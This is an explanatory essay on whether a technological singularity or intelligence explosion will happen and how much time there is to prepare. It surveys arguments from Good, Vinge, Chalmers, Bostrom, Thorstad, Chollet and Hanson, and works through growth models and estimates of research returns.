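# Will there be a technological singularity, and is there time to develop AI cautiously?

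## What is a technological singularity, and what does it mean to have time?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to follow or steer. The idea is that people build machines that are good at research, including research into building better machines. Those machines build better successors, which build better ones in turn, until human researchers can no longer keep up with the work or direct it. Nobody knows whether this will happen. People disagree about how long they have to prepare for it, and about whether they could take longer if they chose to.

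For decades, mostly mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea of a technological singularity. Now researchers at the companies that build AI discuss it too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems write most of the code at those companies, and expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, possibly all of it. The co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

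### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

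The word "singularity" had already come up in the 1950s, in a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam about the acceleration of technology. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made it popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) tied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks, through links between people and computers, or through biology. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. He thought existing models of the world would stop working after that, and said that writers of careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge also quoted Good's argument with its proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought Good had stopped short of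 the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from history that each generation of technology provides the tools to make the next, so progress keeps accelerating. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines, starting with the mechanical devices used in the 1890 US census. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

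### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, including a crisis of complexity and the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. Most of the debate is about three claims, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

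People use "technological singularity" for three different claims. The first is accelerating change. Kurzweil argues that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The second is the event horizon, a term from the physics of black holes. Vinge argues that once minds smarter than ours exist, we cannot predict what they will do or what the world will look like. The third is Good's intelligence explosion, which today means that AI does AI research and speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

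Any of these can be true without the others. Kurzweil's chart shows a century of accelerating improvement in which human engineers did the inventing, so change can accelerate without an intelligence explosion. He also thinks people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, and he uses his curves to do so.

Unpredictability does not require accelerating progress either. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. At first, the machines are so far below people that few notice any progress. Then they pass through the fairly narrow range of human intelligence and surpass it. People may then be unable to predict the machines' plans, even though progress never sped up.

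An intelligence explosion could follow decades of steady, unremarkable progress, and it could stay largely inside the field of AI. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology at large by much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Some things would also stay predictable, just as a spectator who cannot guess a chess computer's next move can still guess who will win.

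Yudkowsky also noticed that the three claims support one another in their modest forms but clash in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the claim that nobody can predict what such minds will do. They also contradict the claim that progress will leave its old trend once machines do the research. So evidence for one kind of singularity is not automatically evidence for another, and a long, smooth curve on a chart is weak evidence about whether Good was right.

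### Steady, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in ways that matter here, though people often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast". Suppose some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years. If growth is linear, the measure gains another 1 every two years. If growth is exponential, it doubles every two years. If growth is hyperbolic, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a simple example, which goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which each doubling makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on.

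| Time since start | Steady | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3½ years | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3¾ years | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 years | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 years | 11 | 1,024 | – |

After one year the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three, but it grows beyond any finite value as it approaches four years. Its doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years, which add up to 4, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. In the exponential column every doubling takes two years, so the numbers become enormous but are finite on any date.

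Growth is exponential when its speed is proportional to size, so doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement. Hyperbolic growth requires the rate to rise faster than this. In the example, doubling the ability quadruples the rate. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote a family of equations in which the speed of growth equals the size raised to some power. Any power above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. In Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a power of 2 leads to infinity at time 1, a power of 1.1 at time 10, and a power of 1.01 at time 100.

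Almost nobody takes the infinity literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, "albeit extraordinarily large". Chan and colleagues point out that some problems can't be solved until others have been, and that hardware can run only so fast. The serious claim is that a hyperbola might describe part of the growth better than an exponential would, before some limit takes over. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That is a mistake, because growth can become too fast for human institutions to keep up with while still being finite.

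A rising growth rate also doesn't prove that a curve is hyperbolic. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but even if the pattern continued forever, the measure would not reach infinity on any date.

### How an AI system gets better

To understand what it would mean for AI to do AI research, it helps to know how AI systems are made. A modern AI system is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values, processes vast amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the system's predictions. In later rounds, the system attempts problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics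 or programming, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

Developers need compute, meaning computing hardware and the calculations it performs, to train, test and run AI systems. A training run for a frontier system can take three months or more. Developers can get a better system by buying more or better chips, or by finding better data or better algorithms, which are the methods that turn data and calculations into ability during training. An algorithm that halves the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability helps a developer about as much as doubling the number of chips.

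Finding such a recipe takes experiments. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares them. The researcher then judges whether the gain will hold at full scale, where a mistake can waste months of machine time. Researchers also clean data, design tests and repair crashed runs. An AI system does AI research when it does these jobs. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research and development, including these, without human labour.

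Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors, which in turn build better ones. It does not guarantee an explosion. Ord uses the term even for cases where people still do nearly all the work, or where the gains soon taper off.

### The software loop and the hardware loop

Better AI can help improve AI further through more than one feedback loop, and some loops are much faster than others. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and code used to build AI, and the improved systems immediately start work on the next improvement. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the main delay in this loop is the time it takes to train a new leading model, about three months. Refining a finished model takes much less time.

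The hardware loop depends on physical production. AI could design better chips, but existing factories would need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a useful number of them. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. AI and robots could also build more chip factories, which takes years. Ord's examples cover a wider range of times. An AI system might rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades.

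In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms, data and code alone would drive AI progress, while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. This could be the most sudden kind of explosion, and it could happen inside one company's data centres. Whether the software loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which compares the growth in research labour from better AI with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Under full automation, progress accelerates while r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues think that even if the software loop is weak, the hardware loop could still produce an explosion, though a less sudden one.

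### Three quantities of time

"Is there time?" sounds like one question, but the answer depends on three separate lengths of time.

Most arguments about dates are about how many years remain until AI research is fully automated. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. One common measure of progress is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an eight-hour time horizon completes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

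The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. How fast it happens is a separate question from when it starts. Full automation could arrive soon but take decades to lead to superintelligence, or arrive late and lead to it within months.

Finally, safety work and institutions take years to develop. Researchers have to learn how to check what highly capable systems are doing and how to keep them under control. Governments have to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional or physical safeguards can take years to set up, and that people who wait for dangerous capabilities to appear before starting will finish too late.

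As a hypothetical example, suppose preparation takes ten years. If full automation is four years away and the takeoff lasts one year, people are five years short. If the takeoff lasts ten years instead, they have enough time, though they would finish the work during the takeoff, as machines become more capable. If full automation is twenty years away, they have enough time even if the takeoff lasts only a month, provided they start soon.

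In practice the calculation is less simple, because AI could help with the preparation. It could speed up safety research, and in computer security defence might move as fast as attack. In other areas AI helps defence less than attack. It might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

The years until full automation and the length of the takeoff may both depend on human choices, above all those of frontier developers (the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of the day) and the governments that regulate them. Developers decide how much compute to spend on automating their own research. Ord lists restrictions that a law, an industry or a single company could adopt, including limits on how much capabilities may rise in a month and enforced halts when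 they reach set levels. A forecast of the date therefore includes a guess, often unstated, about what people will do in the meantime, and whether there is time depends partly on policy.

Proposals for taking more time differ in how far they go. Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping development. A pause stops the development of more capable systems for a time or until some condition is met. In staged development, developers take each new step only after they have met stated safety conditions. One risk of slowing down is overhang, in which unused chips or ideas accumulate and could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the slowdown ends.

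Vinge doubted that any restriction could hold. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. If he was right, competition will determine the pace of development regardless of what any one government wants, and the main choice left is how early to start preparing.

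## Why would machines that design machines cause an explosion?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes only a few sentences, which makes it hard to see where it might go wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split it into three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
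2. If so, AI more intelligent than any person will follow.
3. If so, AI will follow that is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for step 1 and decades for each of the others. Every step carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

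Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Chan and colleagues forecast a much shorter wait. The dispute is now mostly about the later premises.

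Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If they write or train a program, they can probably improve the program or train it for longer. Some methods can't be extended this way. Chalmers points out that getting better at sex doesn't give people more intelligent children, and a more accurate simulation of an average brain is still an average brain. He thinks that even a method that can't be extended would help people find one that can.

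Premise 3 is Good's own reasoning, applied to each new generation of machines in turn.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which holds only if each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

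If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers. Suppose instead that the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail. Every machine still improves on its predecessor, but the total gain never reaches 22%, so self-improvement can go on forever without an explosion.

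The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this problem in one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his argument assumes a fixed minimum gain per generation, which rules out the shrinking series. This makes the argument valid but leaves the assumption unsupported. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, and suspected that his argument might largely depend on it.

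A teacher in a Berkeley audience tested Good's argument by applying it to teaching. Teaching teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Hardly anyone would expect that. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains. AI design may be different, since engineers can enlarge a machine but not a pupil's brain. But the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone can't show that one explosion is more likely than the other.

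Whether the thesis is true also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Say a series of machines scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so that each is twice as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the proportional gains shrink. Chalmers accepts that rescaling intelligence can almost always make the argument fail, and he restricts the argument to scales that match ordinary judgement.

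Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It assumes that one ability, such as programming, amplifies itself, and that another ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with it. Programming ability could instead explode while other abilities lag behind, which he calls a correlation obstacle. Structural obstacles would keep any ability from amplifying itself. For example, intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, or returns might diminish.

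Defeaters, by contrast, leave the ability intact but prevent its use. Some are situational, like disasters or shortages of energy and money. Others are motivational: people may decide against building such machines, governments may forbid them, or the machines may decline to build successors. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion is possible but doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a motivational defeater.

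### Effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort ÷ difficulty

Bostrom calls effort "optimization power", meaning the amount of design work weighted by its quality. He calls difficulty "recalcitrance", meaning the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence.

A simple example is a machine that does all the work of improving itself, with effort equal to its ability. Ability and difficulty both start at 1, so the machine at first improves by 1 unit a year. Its rate of improvement after that depends on how difficulty changes as ability grows.

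| Each time ability doubles, difficulty | Rate at ability 1 | Rate at ability 2 | Rate at ability 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 1 | 4 | 16 | hyperbolic |
| stays the same | 1 | 2 | 4 | exponential |
| doubles | 1 | 1 | 1 | linear |
| quadruples | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ever slower |

Bostrom's most dramatic case uses the top row. He supposes that people working at a constant rate double a system's ability every 18 months, roughly the past rate of improvement in hardware and software combined. The system then starts to contribute as much effort as they do. If people supply an effort of 1 and the machine supplies I, its ability, I, grows at a rate of k(1 + I)I, where k is about 3.85% a month. Starting from I = 1, the machine doubles its ability in seven and a half months, becomes a thousand times as capable shortly before month 18, and reaches infinite ability at month 18.

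Bostrom suggests that improving AI could stay easy because engineers could quickly simplify the first simulated brain, feed a system the Library of Congress, or run it on faster hardware. Perhaps only one insight is missing, or a machine's general reasoning will at some point become good enough for the machine to redesign itself. A participant in an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, objected that spare hardware and unread text are one-off gains that developers have probably used up already. If so, the argument for a fast explosion depends on effort rising enormously.

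### Thorstad's case against the growth claims

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most careful reply to both arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence would grow explosively.

In his version of the singularity hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. This growth continues until there is a discontinuity in human history, with human destiny in the hands of agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

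Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, just as someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first.
- A single component that resists improvement can slow the whole process.
- Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence grows less than proportionally with the computing power behind it.

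New ideas do get harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical limits are real, but these obstacles matter only if they are large enough and arrive early enough. Suppose the second doubling of AI ability takes three times as much research as the first. If the first doubling has made the AI workforce four times as productive, the second still takes only three quarters as long. Physical limits may lie far above human ability. The burden of proof and the link between computing power and intelligence need a closer look because they affect whether to expect an explosion at all.

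Thorstad calls a claim "extraordinary" if it has a low probability before anyone brings specific evidence for it. Sustained hyperbolic growth is rare, and fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. But the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad therefore wants many excellent reasons for the growth claim, and he thinks it is not enough to show that an explosion is possible.

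A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's summary of the paper disputes the starting point, arguing that some economic historians find that world output has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, and that expecting this pattern to continue is not extraordinary. A defender of Thorstad, commenting on Riley Harris's summary, answers that the fastest sustained growth on record is exponential, and that growth sped up in stages. But if growth has jumped to a faster rate before, another jump would also have precedents.

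The burden of proof depends mostly on how much one claims. It would indeed be extraordinary for growth to continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An intelligence explosion that only means several years of AI progress within one year is a much smaller claim, and Thorstad's low starting probability doesn't apply to it. Another of Kruus's readers asked why growth has to be sustained at all, since people could lose control of events soon after machines overtake them. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a discontinuity. That defends Thorstad's definition, but people could still lose control during a short burst.

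Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is Alan Turing. He says Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above the average person's, yet it enabled him to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but designed no computers.

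Chalmers can answer the charge of confusion by talking about design ability throughout, as his version without "intelligence" allows. He can also say that the thesis need not hold forever, since at 10% a generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But Thorstad is right that one example can't show that the thesis holds for that many generations.

Thorstad argues, against Bostrom, that history does not support the 18-month doubling, for two reasons. Hardware capacity may have doubled on such a schedule, but intelligence did not. Research effort also did not stay constant, since keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took about eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971.

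The point about effort is weaker than it looks. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about three million, so engineers in 2014 were adding about three million times as many per chip each year as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort. Difficulty in Bostrom's sense, the effort per unit added, had fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If a machine's research effort rose in proportion to its hardware capacity, these figures imply that capacity would grow at a rate proportional to roughly its own 1.8th power, which is enough for hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on whether doubling the hardware doubles the intelligence.

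### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

Thorstad thinks intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in step with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which Thorstad finds hard to believe. If intelligence lags behind hardware, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

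As Chalmers points out, the same progress can be linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly on that scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. A measure in hours of skilled work, such as the time horizon, could also grow exponentially while test scores rose slowly. For the same reason, exponential growth in transistor counts does not show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

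The commenter who raised long-run growth suggests a better answer, which is to measure the amount of research instead of intelligence. If investment in AI research lowers the cost of the equivalent of a researcher's year of work quickly enough, the amount of research can grow hyperbolically, even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. The commenter concedes that this would show only that AI systems can supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour, not that they will become orders of magnitude smarter than people. But the extra labour may matter just as much in practice.

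Chalmers similarly argues that even if intelligence has a ceiling, machines close to it could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a machine that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. In this form, the argument's claim is that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, rather than that smarter machines design proportionately smarter machines. Researchers can try to measure r.

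### Is intelligence in the brain or in its surroundings?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argues that intelligence only works as part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, and Chollet thinks this is because they are limited by their surroundings rather than by their brains.

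According to Chollet, civilisation is what improves itself, with its books, computers and millions of cooperating people. It has long done so, and AI would be one more of its tools. He thinks it makes only steady, linear progress because bottlenecks appear as fast as the tools improve.

Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky points out that the real world is full of patterns, so it isn't a random draw from all possible problems. For example, one simple rule for predicting coin flips gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule will learn the bias of any coin,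 but it will never detect that a sequence strictly alternates, which a person sees at once. In a world with patterns, then, some minds are more general than others, and a machine could be more general than people.

The argument from clever people also fails, because human brains are all much the same design and we can learn little from the differences between them about what other designs could do. For example, nobody could have predicted from the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans, who are only slightly different apes, would walk on the Moon.

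Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This disproves the general claim that no single system can outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation. It is weaker evidence about research, because Go has fixed rules and an automatic score. A program can therefore play millions of games entirely on a computer, whereas an AI researcher has to train models to find out whether an idea works.

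Chollet's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, in which the surroundings that limit an AI researcher are the chips and the time for experiments. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for ordinary computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still fit a year of progress into about a week.

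Chollet has since compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", in a post quoted in Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but thinks the rest of Chollet's argument is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right, a limit on how well a mind learns from experience wouldn't limit how many such minds can work at once, or how fast they work.

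### One project or the whole economy?

Chollet's belief that civilisation does the improving has a forerunner in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects a long exchange of blog posts from 2008. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected a broader and slower change, more like the Industrial Revolution.

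Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can dominate most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start of many years on the most powerful invention of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools take "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

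Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a leader can pull ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when competitors have very unequal resources, and when early wins bring in more resources. It shrinks when information leaks and when competitors share standards or depend on one another for supplies. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs mainly because information leaked more easily.

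Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was missing its most important part, because better software did not give Engelbart's team better brains. Similarly, evolution has transformed species while hardly changing how evolution itself works, and science has accumulated discoveries while the human brain has stayed the same. An AI that redesigns itself would improve its own ability to make improvements, so past growth rates would be a poor guide. To the objection that each step might take exponentially more work, he replied that natural selection turned apes into people under roughly constant pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step.

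Hanson tested this theory against history. If the deepest changes have the largest effects, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but as far as he could tell, the three jumps were similar in size. He added that a machine able to change its own design might not have the wisdom to improve it, which again raises the question of the proportionality thesis.

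Modern AI gives each of them some support. Developers find better training methods through many experiments and small gains, as Hanson would expect. But a company can run thousands of copies of the same AI researcher and let them share every result, so a single data centre could hold the large community that Engelbart lacked. Whether rivals could keep up would depend on Hanson's other conditions, especially how quickly results leak and how evenly chips are distributed.

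## Under what conditions would AI research speed itself up?

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues derive r from the Jones model, an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995.

### The equation behind r

The model tracks software quality, A, which covers algorithms, data and code but not chips. If this year's methods need only a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. The other quantity is research labour, E, meaning the amount of effective research work going on at one time. The equation is:

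dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side, dA/dt, is how fast software quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to work with:

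growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Doubling research labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling software quality divides it by 2^β.

While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies hire, but under full automation it depends on A. If better software reduces the computation needed to run AI systems, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. Better software could instead make training more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable system rather than more copies. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth, but Chan and colleagues assume that research labour doubles in this case as well. They admit that the assumption is questionable.

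If E rises in proportion to A, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. It stays constant at r = 1, which gives exponential growth, and falls if r is below 1. This version of the model leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

### Harder ideas don't settle the matter

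There is good evidence that β is above zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that ideas were getting harder to find in all of them. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes their estimate that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to make up for it. AI also has easy gains that developers can make only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

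But r can be well above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. If growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer chips, the eighteenfold rise in effort that Thorstad cites is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software now takes to double training efficiency.

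The table compares this with a case where the two exponents are swapped. With λ = 1.01 and β = 1.40, r is about 0.72, and each doubling takes 31% longer than the last. All times are in months.

| Doubling of software quality | Length if r = 1.39 | Total time | Length if r = 0.72 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 18.1 |
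| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 41.5 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 22.8 | 81.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 39.1 | 150.7 |

With r at 1.39, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times the speed, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. With r at 0.72, the same nine doublings take twelve and a half years. There is no explosion in this case, even though software still becomes 512 times as good and AI does all the work of improving AI.

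In the accelerating case, the model must eventually break down. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 19 months. Software quality would become infinite about two months after progress reached ten times its present speed. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before month 19, but we can't use it to predict when. It might fail at month 18, after an enormous acceleration, or at month 6, after hardly any.

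### How large would the automated workforce be?

The example starts at today's pace of progress, but full automation could begin with a large jump in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the new workforce from tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

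The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that now serves customers. But even a small fraction of 20 million would be a big increase, and the workforce could then grow quickly. The price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better chips. At those rates, the same money would buy a hundred times as much AI labour after between eight months and two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

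If r is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but a jump like this could still compress years of progress into months. Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by ten on the first day, and that r is 0.72, as in the right-hand columns of the table. Progress starts about ten times faster, and the nine doublings take 15 months instead of the twelve and a half years they would take without the jump. By the end, progress has slowed to roughly today's pace. In those 15 months, a company would still have made as much progress as it would in 40 months at today's pace.

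### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made the main estimates of r for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. The estimates depend on how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved. As a stand-in for research effort, they counted papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For software improvement, they used existing estimates for each field.

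Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. They estimate a 90% chance that the true value for language models is between 1.07 and 3.21. The equivalent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so r could easily be below 1 in both of those fields.

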